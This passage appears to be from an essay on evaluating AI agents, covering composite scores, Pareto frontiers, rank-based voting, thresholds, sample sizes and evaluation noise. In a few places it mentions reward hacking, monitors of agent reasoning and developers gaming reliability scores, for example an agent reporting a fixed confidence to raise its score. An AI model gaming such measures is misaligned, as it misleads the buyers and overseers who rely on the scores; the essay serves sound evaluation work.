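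The method assumes that a gain of a given size on an axis is worth the same whatever the starting score, and that strength on one axis can always make up for weakness on another. It also can never rank certain balanced agents first. Suppose agent D scores 0.78, 0.52, 0.69 and 0.56. No agent dominates it, but its score on every axis is slightly below the average of A, B and C. At least one of those three will therefore score higher overall whatever the weights, even though a buyer who wants no serious weakness might reasonably prefer D.

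### How the cost scale can change the order

Costs have no natural maximum, so an evaluator has to decide how to turn dollars into a score. Min-max scaling, which Mehta's CLEAR framework uses, gives the cheapest agent 1 and the most expensive 0:

efficiency = (highest cost − cost) / (highest cost − lowest cost)

This gives A, B and C efficiency scores of 0, 1 and 0.40. Under equal weights, B now leads with 0.713, followed by C with 0.675 and A with 0.500. B has overtaken C although the agents, their costs and the weights have not changed.

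With this scaling, a score also depends on which other agents are in the test. Adding a fourth agent that costs $5.40 per task raises C's efficiency to 0.88 and its average to 0.795, which puts C ahead of B again. Any added agent that costs more than about $1.73 per task also puts C ahead, however badly that agent performs. Fixed reference points, such as $0 and $2, avoid this problem, but someone has to choose them.

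### Minimum thresholds

A threshold removes every agent that scores below it. A robustness threshold of 0.7 removes A, however many tasks A completes. A threshold of 0.5 on every axis leaves only C, and raising it to 0.7 leaves no agents. Because several agents can pass a threshold, a second rule is usually needed to choose among them.

The method assumes that an agent that scores below the minimum on one axis can't make up for it on another. That is plausible for leaking customers' data but less plausible for cost. The method also accepts a score of 0.70 and rejects 0.69, so a drop of 0.01 in measured robustness would eliminate B.

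In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) combine a weighted score with minimum requirements. They rate 40 engineering features of a released agent, such as limits on how long a run can continue, and assign the agent a level from 0 to 7. To reach a level, an agent needs a high enough weighted score and must also meet that level's minimum requirements. When they applied this method to 30 public code repositories, the minimum requirements determined the levels and the weights made no difference. Levels above two require safety behavior demonstrated in actual runs, but the assessors had only code and documentation.

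Naik and colleagues could not determine a level for 12 of the 30 agents because the model judges had not seen the necessary files. They report such cases as undetermined instead of failed. The same distinction matters when an agent has no interpretability score, because it is unknown whether the agent meets a floor of 0.5.

A related rule ranks agents by their worst score. Naik and colleagues cite the ML Test Score, an older checklist for machine-learning systems, which takes the lowest of four section scores so that developers can't neglect any section. By this rule, A scores 0.30, B 0.40 and C 0.50. D comes first with 0.52, though no weighted average would choose it.

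### Why the frontier stops narrowing the choice

A, B and C are all on the Pareto frontier. Finding the frontier requires no weights, only that higher scores are better on each axis. Rescaling the costs doesn't change the frontier as long as cheaper agents still score higher. But the frontier doesn't rule out any of the buyer's three agents.

If only performance and efficiency count, B dominates C, but adding axes tends to enlarge the frontier and can do so quickly. If scores on different axes were unrelated, one agent would beat another on all d axes with probability 1/2ᵈ, which is 1/4 for two axes and 1/16 for four. With ten such agents, the frontier would contain an average of 2.9 agents on two axes, 5.1 on three and 6.9 on four. On twelve axes, the number of reliability metrics in the Princeton study, it would nearly always contain all ten.

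In practice, more agents are on the frontier when the axes conflict than when the same agents tend to do well on several of them. A frontier is therefore most useful when the buyer compares agents on two or three axes they care about and discards those that are not on it.

### Ranks as votes

Another method ranks the agents on each axis and adds up the ranks, and the lowest total wins. This avoids the problem of scales, because only the order on each axis counts. Benchmarks often average measures that are not alike, and *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight rank-based rules as alternatives to averaging. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that averaging is especially doubtful for criteria such as interpretability, where the difference between two scores may have no clear meaning.

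However, ranks ignore the size of a difference. C leads B by 0.10 on robustness, and this counts as one place. Its lead over B on interpretability counts as two places only because A's score falls between theirs.

Suppose we add agent E, with scores of 0.72, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.30. B is better than E on every axis, so there is no reason to choose E over B.

| Agent | Performance | Efficiency | Robustness | Interpretability | Total | Total after E joins |
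|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | **8** |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | **7** | 9 |

Adding agent E to the test moves first place from agent C to agent B. E ranks below B but above C on task performance and resource efficiency, so C drops one place on each. On robustness and interpretability, E ranks below both. B keeps its place on all four axes because E is below it on every one.

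Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, explain this problem by treating a benchmark as an election in which models are the candidates and tasks are the voters. Arrow's theorem, a result from 1950 about voting, says that with three or more candidates no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking from any combination of votes.
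- If every voter prefers x to y, so does the result.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders those two.

Adding up ranks violates the last condition. Zhang and Hardt also tested 18 existing benchmarks, some based on scores and some on ranks, and found that the more the tasks differed in which models did best, the more the overall ranking shifted after irrelevant changes. Evaluators measure the four axes separately because they expect different agents to do best on each, so a ranking that combines the axes may be similarly unstable.

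Gordienko and colleagues treat metrics as the voters instead. Their metrics were the accuracy, response time and response length of language models answering exam questions in 57 subjects. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third and GPT-3.5 fifth among 15 models. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved GPT-3.5 up to fourth and Claude 3 Opus down to fifth. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

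Comparing two models at a time by majority vote prevents these reversals, but the results can go in a circle. In one subject, formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. A search across models and metrics found circles in 51 subjects, but about 94% of the majority votes gave a consistent ranking across all the combinations Gordienko and colleagues tested. The figure was 81% with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics.

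Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a consistent ranking, because it concerns rules that must work for every possible combination of votes, and real metrics follow patterns. For example, each metric's scores may peak at one model size and fall as models get larger or smaller. If the number of metrics is odd, comparing each pair of models by majority vote, with one vote per metric, then always gives a consistent ranking.

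When the votes form a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other. If there is none, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and let the buyer choose from that group according to their priorities. This procedure eliminates none of A, B and C, because C beats A on three axes but the other two pairs tie at two axes each. An odd number of axes would at least prevent these even splits.

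### Formulas in use

Published composites mix these methods. The overall reliability score of Rabanser and colleagues is an average of averages, so its weights are less equal than they look. The Brier score, which measures the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence, gets a third of the weight. Outcome consistency, resource consistency and the three robustness tests each get a ninth. The two measures of how similar an agent's actions are each get an eighteenth.

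Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate hard constraint and any deterioration in it as a breach. But their safety score is an average, so it can hide the rare disasters that led them to separate it. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of runs scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs (1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99). A company that wants to exclude the first agent needs a limit on severe violations rather than on the combined score.

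The Coding Agent Index weights its three benchmarks equally, but they differ in size, so individual tasks carry different weights. Solving ten more tasks adds about 5.1 points to the index on Terminal-Bench, the smallest benchmark, but at most 2.5 on FrontierCode-AA, the largest. The index covers only task performance. Artificial Analysis plots the index against cost with a Pareto line, and shows tokens and time in separate charts. It therefore averages within one axis and leaves the trade-off between axes to the reader, which is easier to defend than averaging all the axes together.

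The components also change between versions. Artificial Analysis built version 1.3 from DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench v2 and SWE-Atlas-QnA, so an agent's score on it is not comparable with its score on version 2.1.

CLEAR does combine different axes. Its score is

CLEAR = w_C × cost + w_L × latency + w_E × efficacy + w_A × assurance + w_R × reliability

with min-max scaling for cost and latency, and weights of 0.2 unless the user changes them. Mehta suggests, for example, a weight of 0.4 for reliability and 0.3 for assurance in financial services.

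Applying the default weights to Mehta's results for six agents, with policy adherence as the assurance score, gives 0.87 for Domain-Tuned, 0.80 for ReAct-GPT-o3, 0.74 for Plan-Execute, 0.70 for ToolFormer, 0.63 for ReAct-GPT4 and 0.45 for Reflexion. This is also their order from cheapest to most expensive. Min-max scaling spreads cost and latency from 0 to 1, while efficacy varies only from 68.7% to 74.1%. As a result, although the five measures have equal weights, cost can separate two agents' scores by up to 0.2 and efficacy by at most 0.011.

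CLASSic has a similar list of measures but no composite formula. Aisera's *AI agent Benchmarking Framework* reports them side by side. On requests to an IT help desk, Aisera's own agents had the highest accuracy (82.7%), the highest stability and the lowest cost, and tied for the lowest latency, so they would have come first on those four measures under any weights. Aisera designed the test and sells the winning agents, so the result needs independent confirmation.

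### Whether composites predict success in use

Mehta reports that CLEAR predicts "production success" with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for efficacy alone. The study measured success by asking 15 people who lead AI deployments to review results on 40 tasks each and rate readiness for deployment on a five-point scale. These ratings are relevant evidence, but the study did not follow any agents into production, so it doesn't show whether they succeeded with customers.

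The correlations are also hard to reconstruct. Across the six agents, the default composite correlates with efficacy at about −0.8, so ratings that closely followed the composite would have to correlate negatively with efficacy. The reported correlation of 0.41 must come from a finer breakdown or a different version of the score. Its p-value of 0.03 implies about 28 data points, which doesn't match the number of agents (6), experts (15) or ratings (600).

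One of the inputs is also puzzling, because Domain-Tuned succeeded eight times in a row on 72.8% of tasks but had an ordinary success rate of 70.3%. The first rate can't exceed the second on the same tasks, but Mehta measured repeated success on a sample of 60 of the 300 tasks, and those 60 may have been easier. I would treat the validation of CLEAR as a promising pilot at most.

There is even less evidence for CLASSic. *Top of the CLASS* (Wornow, Garodia and colleagues, 2025) has the strength of using 2,133 real conversations from seven business areas, but the task was only to choose which of 423 workflows to start, not to carry it out. Neither the paper nor Aisera reports whether agents with better scores did better after deployment.

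### One number or several, and how developers can game them

The best argument for a single score is that choosing between agents involves a trade-off anyway. A company that picks B over C values lower cost and a few more completed tasks above robustness and readable traces. Publishing the weights lets colleagues see and dispute that judgment. Automated tuning also needs one objective to maximize, and a single score is convenient for a first look at dozens of agents. Artificial Analysis recommends its index for quick comparison, but says to read it alongside the separate benchmark scores.

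However, a composite can give a high score to an agent that is unfit for the job. Mehta holds that critical work requires an agent to succeed eight times in a row on at least 80% of tasks. None of the six agents meets this requirement, including Domain-Tuned, which has the highest composite. A composite also doesn't show a developer what to fix, and weights that suit one buyer may be wrong for another.

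A combined score also encourages developers to improve whichever component is easiest. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimize reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, which would create a false sense of security. For example, if Claude 3 Haiku had always reported its own success rate on the airline tasks, 20.5%, as its confidence, its Brier score would have been about 0.84 instead of 0.38, and its overall reliability under their formula would have been 0.15 higher. It would have completed no more tasks and been no better at identifying which ones had failed.

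When scores depend on the other entrants, developers can also manipulate the ranking by submitting extra agents. B's developer could submit E, a deliberately weakened version of B, to move B ahead of C in the sum of ranks. Under min-max scaling, C's developer could respond by submitting a very expensive agent. Fixed scales and pairwise comparisons prevent both, but they don't stop developers from tuning an agent to the benchmark. Thresholds don't either, since a developer can stop improving an agent's robustness once it scores 0.70.

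For these reasons, a sensible order is to reject agents that miss any threshold the buyer requires, then discard dominated agents, and use weights only to choose among those that remain. The separate scores should stay visible, and the buyer should check whether small changes in the weights change the winner.

### Different thresholds for supervised and unsupervised agents

The right thresholds depend on what happens between an agent's mistake and its consequences. If an agent succeeds with probability p and a reviewer catches a share d of its failures before they take effect, the share of tasks with an uncaught failure is

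(1 − p)(1 − d)

If an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and a reviewer catches 95% of its failures, 5 failures get through in every 1,000 tasks. Without a reviewer, 100 get through, and the agent would need a success rate of 99.5% to reduce that to 5. With a reviewer who catches only 80% of failures, it would need 97.5%.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. They consider unpredictable failure on 10% of tasks unacceptable in an agent that acts alone. They suggest that a company set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot into production. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard website goes further and recommends certification before deployment. Neither gives numerical minimums, which would have to depend on the harm a failure could cause. Aviation, one of the fields they take as a model, aims for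 no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Which axes need a floor can also depend on how the agent is used. In supervised use, a reviewer has to follow the agent's work, so a company might require at least 0.5 for interpretability. That removes B, and the company could then choose A for its performance. For unsupervised use, it might instead require at least 0.7 for robustness, which removes A and leaves B, which performs better than C. If the company also wants to investigate failures afterwards, it needs both floors, and only C meets them.

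Supervision can also vary within one job. A customer-service agent could issue small refunds by itself and wait for approval on large ones, with a separate threshold for each. The deciding factor is whether the review comes before the action, because reading the trace the next morning may show why the agent sent the money but won't recover it.

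## Running a four-axis evaluation: samples, budget and error

A robustness threshold of 0.70 is useful only if the evaluation can distinguish an agent whose true score is 0.72 from one whose true score is 0.68. With 26 tasks and a 70% success rate under ordinary conditions, one extra failure under changed conditions lowers the score by about 0.05, so the result of a single task could determine whether an agent passes. Evaluators need enough runs of the right kind and a test setup that stays the same throughout.

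### What one set of logs can cover

Zhu and colleagues keep each run's tool calls, final records, logs and runtime data so they can later score other properties, such as safety, without rerunning the agents. One ordinary run of each task gives a first estimate of success, cost, tokens and time. A judge can then check the same traces for broken rules, reward hacking and legibility, but other measures need separate runs.

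| Measure | Extra runs |
|---|---|
| Success, cost, time, rule violations, legibility | None |
| Calibration and discrimination | None, if the harness asks for the agent's confidence at the end of each run |
| Consistency of results, actions and spending | Repeats of each task |
| Robustness to rewording, faults and new formats | Runs under each changed condition |
| Resistance to attack | Runs with attacks, preferably many attempts per task |
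| Monitorability, by intervention tests | About 30 runs per item with the intervention and 30 without |

Intervention tests need by far the most runs. With 165 items, they would take 9,900 runs, though many items are single questions that cost much less than an agent task. Outcome-property tests can use existing traces, provided the evaluator can tell from the result which agents cheated.

### Pricing 1,980 runs

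Under a plan like the one Rabanser and colleagues drew up for GAIA's 165 tasks, each task gets five unchanged runs, five runs with different paraphrases, one with injected faults and one in a changed environment. That makes twelve runs per task, or 1,980 in total, compared with 165 if each task were run once.

On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of $13 per evaluation on ScienceAgentBench, the cheapest benchmark, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, the most expensive. Twelve passes would cost about $156 and $5,400 respectively. ScienceAgentBench has 102 tasks and Online Mind2Web has 300, so at the same prices per task, the 1,980 runs would cost roughly $250 to $3,000 per agent. Some models cost far more. The group skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected one evaluation to cost about $20,000, which would make twelve passes about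 $240,000.

Evaluators can save money by concentrating repeat runs on a baseline. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran eight baseline settings three times each to measure how much success and cost vary by chance. It then ran 15 of its 24 modified settings only once, assuming that a modified agent varies about as much as the baseline, and repeated the other nine to check that assumption.

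### More tasks or more repeats

If an agent attempts n independent tasks once each and succeeds on a share p of them, the standard error of its success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 26 tasks and 70% success, this is about 9 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 52% to 88%.

Part of this error arises because the benchmark contains only a sample of possible tasks, and part because each run is partly luck. Let B be the variance in true success rates between tasks, and W the average variance between runs of the same task. With K runs per task,

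standard error = √(B/n + W/(nK))

Repeats reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. At 70% success, B and W add up to 0.21. If B is two thirds of that, the errors are as follows.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 26 tasks, one run each | 26 | 9.0 points |
| 26 tasks, five runs each | 130 | 7.7 points |
| 26 tasks, unlimited runs | – | 7.3 points |
| 130 tasks, one run each | 130 | 4.0 points |

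*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of 512 runs each. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so results varied between runs on only 35. As a result, a session's score had a standard deviation of only 1.01 points between repeats, compared with 1.75 if all 512 runs had been independent with the same chance of success.

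The smaller figure applies only to repeating the test on the same 128 tasks. For a new sample of similar tasks, the same data imply a standard error of about 3 points. The usual formula, applied to all 512 runs, therefore overstates the error for a repeat test and understates it for new tasks. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which ran one agent three times on 26 engineering tasks, likewise found a wider interval when it resampled tasks as well as runs.

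Repeating a task is more useful when its outcome often changes between runs. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, repeated trials of the same scenario accounted for more of the variance than differences between scenarios did, on all nine metrics. An evaluator can run a small pilot with repeats to see which source of variance is larger in their own test.

A single run leaves considerable uncertainty about a setup's score, even on a large benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve setups ten times each on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Each setup's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't help, and repeated attempts at the same bug often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. A reported gain of two or three points from single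 runs may therefore be luck.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Agents being compared should attempt the same tasks. A hard task tends to lower both scores, so much of its effect cancels out when an evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Suppose agents A and B each attempt 100 tasks once. Both pass 63, only A passes 9, only B passes 1, and both fail the remaining 27, so A scores 72% and B 64%.

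If an evaluator treats the scores as separate samples, the 8-point gap has a standard error of 6.6 points and could easily be due to chance. A paired comparison takes the difference on each task, which is zero for 90 of them. This lowers the standard error to 3.1 points, and the gap becomes statistically significant.

When agents repeat tasks, the evaluator averages each agent's runs on a task before taking the difference between agents, so that repeats don't count as extra tasks. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) did this with three runs per task, and pairing made several of its main results significant. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), five tasks with three repeats gave each setup 15 runs but yielded only five differences. The test statistic was 2.41, below the 2.776 needed for significance.

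Related tasks, such as bugs from the same software project, also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks. *MARO* (2026) follows Miller's 2024 recommendation to combine paired differences with clustered standard errors, which account for these relationships.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating the necessary sample before testing. For paired tasks with one run per agent, an 80% chance of detecting a gap g at the usual 5% significance level takes about

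n = 7.8 × (d − g²)/g²

tasks, where d is the share of tasks on which the two agents get different results. Detecting a 3-point gap between agents that differ on 10% of tasks would take about 860.

Using too few runs can lead an evaluator to choose the worse agent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared pairings of coding agents and models by their average score over three runs. The weaker pairing scored higher in 28% to 44% of possible draws of three runs. Detecting the widest gap between two agents using the same model would have taken about 66 runs of each agent.

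### Why five repeats overstate consistency

More repeats also reduce a bias in outcome consistency. If an agent's success rate, p, is one half on every task, its true score, (2p − 1)², is zero. But five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, so every task's measured score is above zero.

| Successes in five runs | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 2/32 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 4 | 10/32 | 0.36 |
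| 2 or 3 | 20/32 | 0.04 |

The average is 0.0625 + 0.1125 + 0.025 = 0.2. In general, K runs add 4p(1 − p)/K to the expected score. More tasks don't reduce this bias, because every task has it. An evaluator can remove it from the benchmark average, C, with

corrected consistency = (K × C − 1)/(K − 1)

For C = 0.2 and K = 5, the result is zero. If GPT-5.5's score of 0.829 on τ-bench comes from three runs per task, as its accuracy suggests, the corrected score is about 0.74. The correction doesn't change the order of agents with the same number of runs, but it matters when the number of runs differs or when a buyer has set a threshold. Individual tasks can have negative corrected scores, and rounding those up to zero would bring back some of the bias.

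### Faults in the apparatus

All these calculations assume that the agent stays the same between runs. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping the same endpoint, the address where a harness sends its calls. OpenRouter, which passes requests to several providers, could by default serve copies of a model with different numerical precision under one name. An evaluator who runs A in March and B in June may also be comparing two versions of the service.

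Scaffolds can also break. Several agents stopped working when OpenAI removed one setting from its interface for o3 and o4-mini. Some scaffolds fail without an error message, which makes the model look worse. Rate limits can also make a model look worse. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports that they lowered some models' completion rates and may have biased its comparison. Faulty scoring can distort results even more. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), repairing a scoring harness lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed the ranking of the top agents.

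Leaving out tasks that won't run also makes a score less certain. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. An agent that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set.

Computing resources can change what a benchmark measures. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap. Between the strictest and the loosest, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

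Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes on tasks they would have failed anyway. Resources beyond that let them try new approaches, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic therefore advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. It also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, but did not measure this formally.

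Buran and Čadek observe in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated agent evaluations often vary more than the binomial formula predicts. If each task has a fixed chance of success and the runs are independent, repeats should vary less than the formula predicts. A shared disturbance, such as a slow server, might help explain the extra variation because it could make many tasks fail together. Rerunning all the tasks on the same afternoon might not reveal it.

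### When model judges disagree

A model judge can give a different verdict when it grades the same work again. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) tested this on chat answers and found that an unchanged rerun moved the total by about a point but changed 21.2% of individual outcomes. The total may therefore be steady enough for a ranking even when single verdicts are unreliable for choosing which runs a person should inspect.

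The agent and the judge can also both vary between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one setup 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, which tests tool use, and scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Each time, the agent redid the tasks and the judge wrote new criteria, so the range doesn't show how much of the variation came from each.

Judges also differ in strictness. On the dialogue benchmark MT-Bench, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance to differences between judges when only one judge grades the answers. A judge's strictness affects a ranking only if it is stricter with some agents than with others. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that a fixed judge's error rate can depend on which agent it grades. On τ-bench, this once led to a confident choice of the worse agent. Grading again with the same judge won't correct such an error.

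*SLR-Eval* (2026) uses model judges from three companies and takes three verdicts from each on every criterion. This reduces dependence on any one judge but does not reduce errors that all three share, so evaluators also need human labels. Those labels also depend on who gives them. In *AlphaEval* (2026), a model judge's verdicts matched a strict expert's on 85.0% of 1,000 rubric points and a lenient expert's on 89.7%.

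### Dividing the variance

To decide what to buy more of, evaluators can estimate how much each source contributes. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, did this for 29,923 runs from HAL, using a method first developed for psychological tests. They measure a ranking's reliability from 0 to 1, according to how well it should hold up with new tasks and scaffolds. For models on one benchmark with n tasks and a scaffolds,

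reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/a + E/(na))

M is the variance between models that persists across conditions. T and S measure how much the models' relative performance shifts between tasks and between scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance. Adding tasks doesn't reduce S/a, where a is the number of scaffolds. If S equals M and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + ½), or about 0.67, however many tasks the evaluator adds.

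On Online Mind2Web, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete agents, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold, had a reliability of at least 0.935 on every benchmark. HAL is therefore much more useful for choosing a finished agent than for choosing a model to put in a new scaffold.

Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability of model rankings across varied work from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set costs over $47,000. These projections are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

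HAL's data contain too few repeats of the same agent on the same task to isolate run-to-run variation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measured this variation on three tasks, excluding runs in which the agent made no genuine attempt. Differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs explained the other 53.9%. By the study's formula, running each configuration five times instead of once would raise the reliability of a comparison within one task from 0.46 to about 0.81. Pan and colleagues also recommend checking whether an apparent difference between agents comes from particular tasks that suit one of them.

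### What a report should state

- For task performance, a report should give the number of tasks and runs per task, a standard error that treats tasks as the sample, and paired differences between agents. It should also count crashes, timeouts, refusals and omitted tasks.
- For resource efficiency, it should list tokens by type, prices with their date, and the median and 95th percentile of cost and time as well as the averages. It should describe the hardware and how many runs shared it.
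- For robustness, it should give the number of repeats behind each consistency score, whether the score corrects for small samples, and the success rate under each changed condition. Attack results need a description of the attacker and the number of attempts.
- For interpretability, it should name the monitor, say whether it read full reasoning, a summary or only actions, and give its true positive and true negative rates separately. Intervention tests also need the number of items that qualified.
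- For every axis, it should identify the model version, provider, scaffold and test dates, state both the guaranteed resources and the hard limit, and report how often any judge agreed with people.

Current leaderboards leave out much of this. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too rarely give even the number of runs. HAL's main leaderboard has so few repeats that readers can't estimate how much most results would change on a second run. That leaderboard, Princeton's reliability dashboard and the Artificial Analysis coding index all omit interpretability, and only the dashboard scores robustness. HAL publishes its traces, so outsiders can add some of the missing measures, such as how often agents break rules, without paying for new runs.
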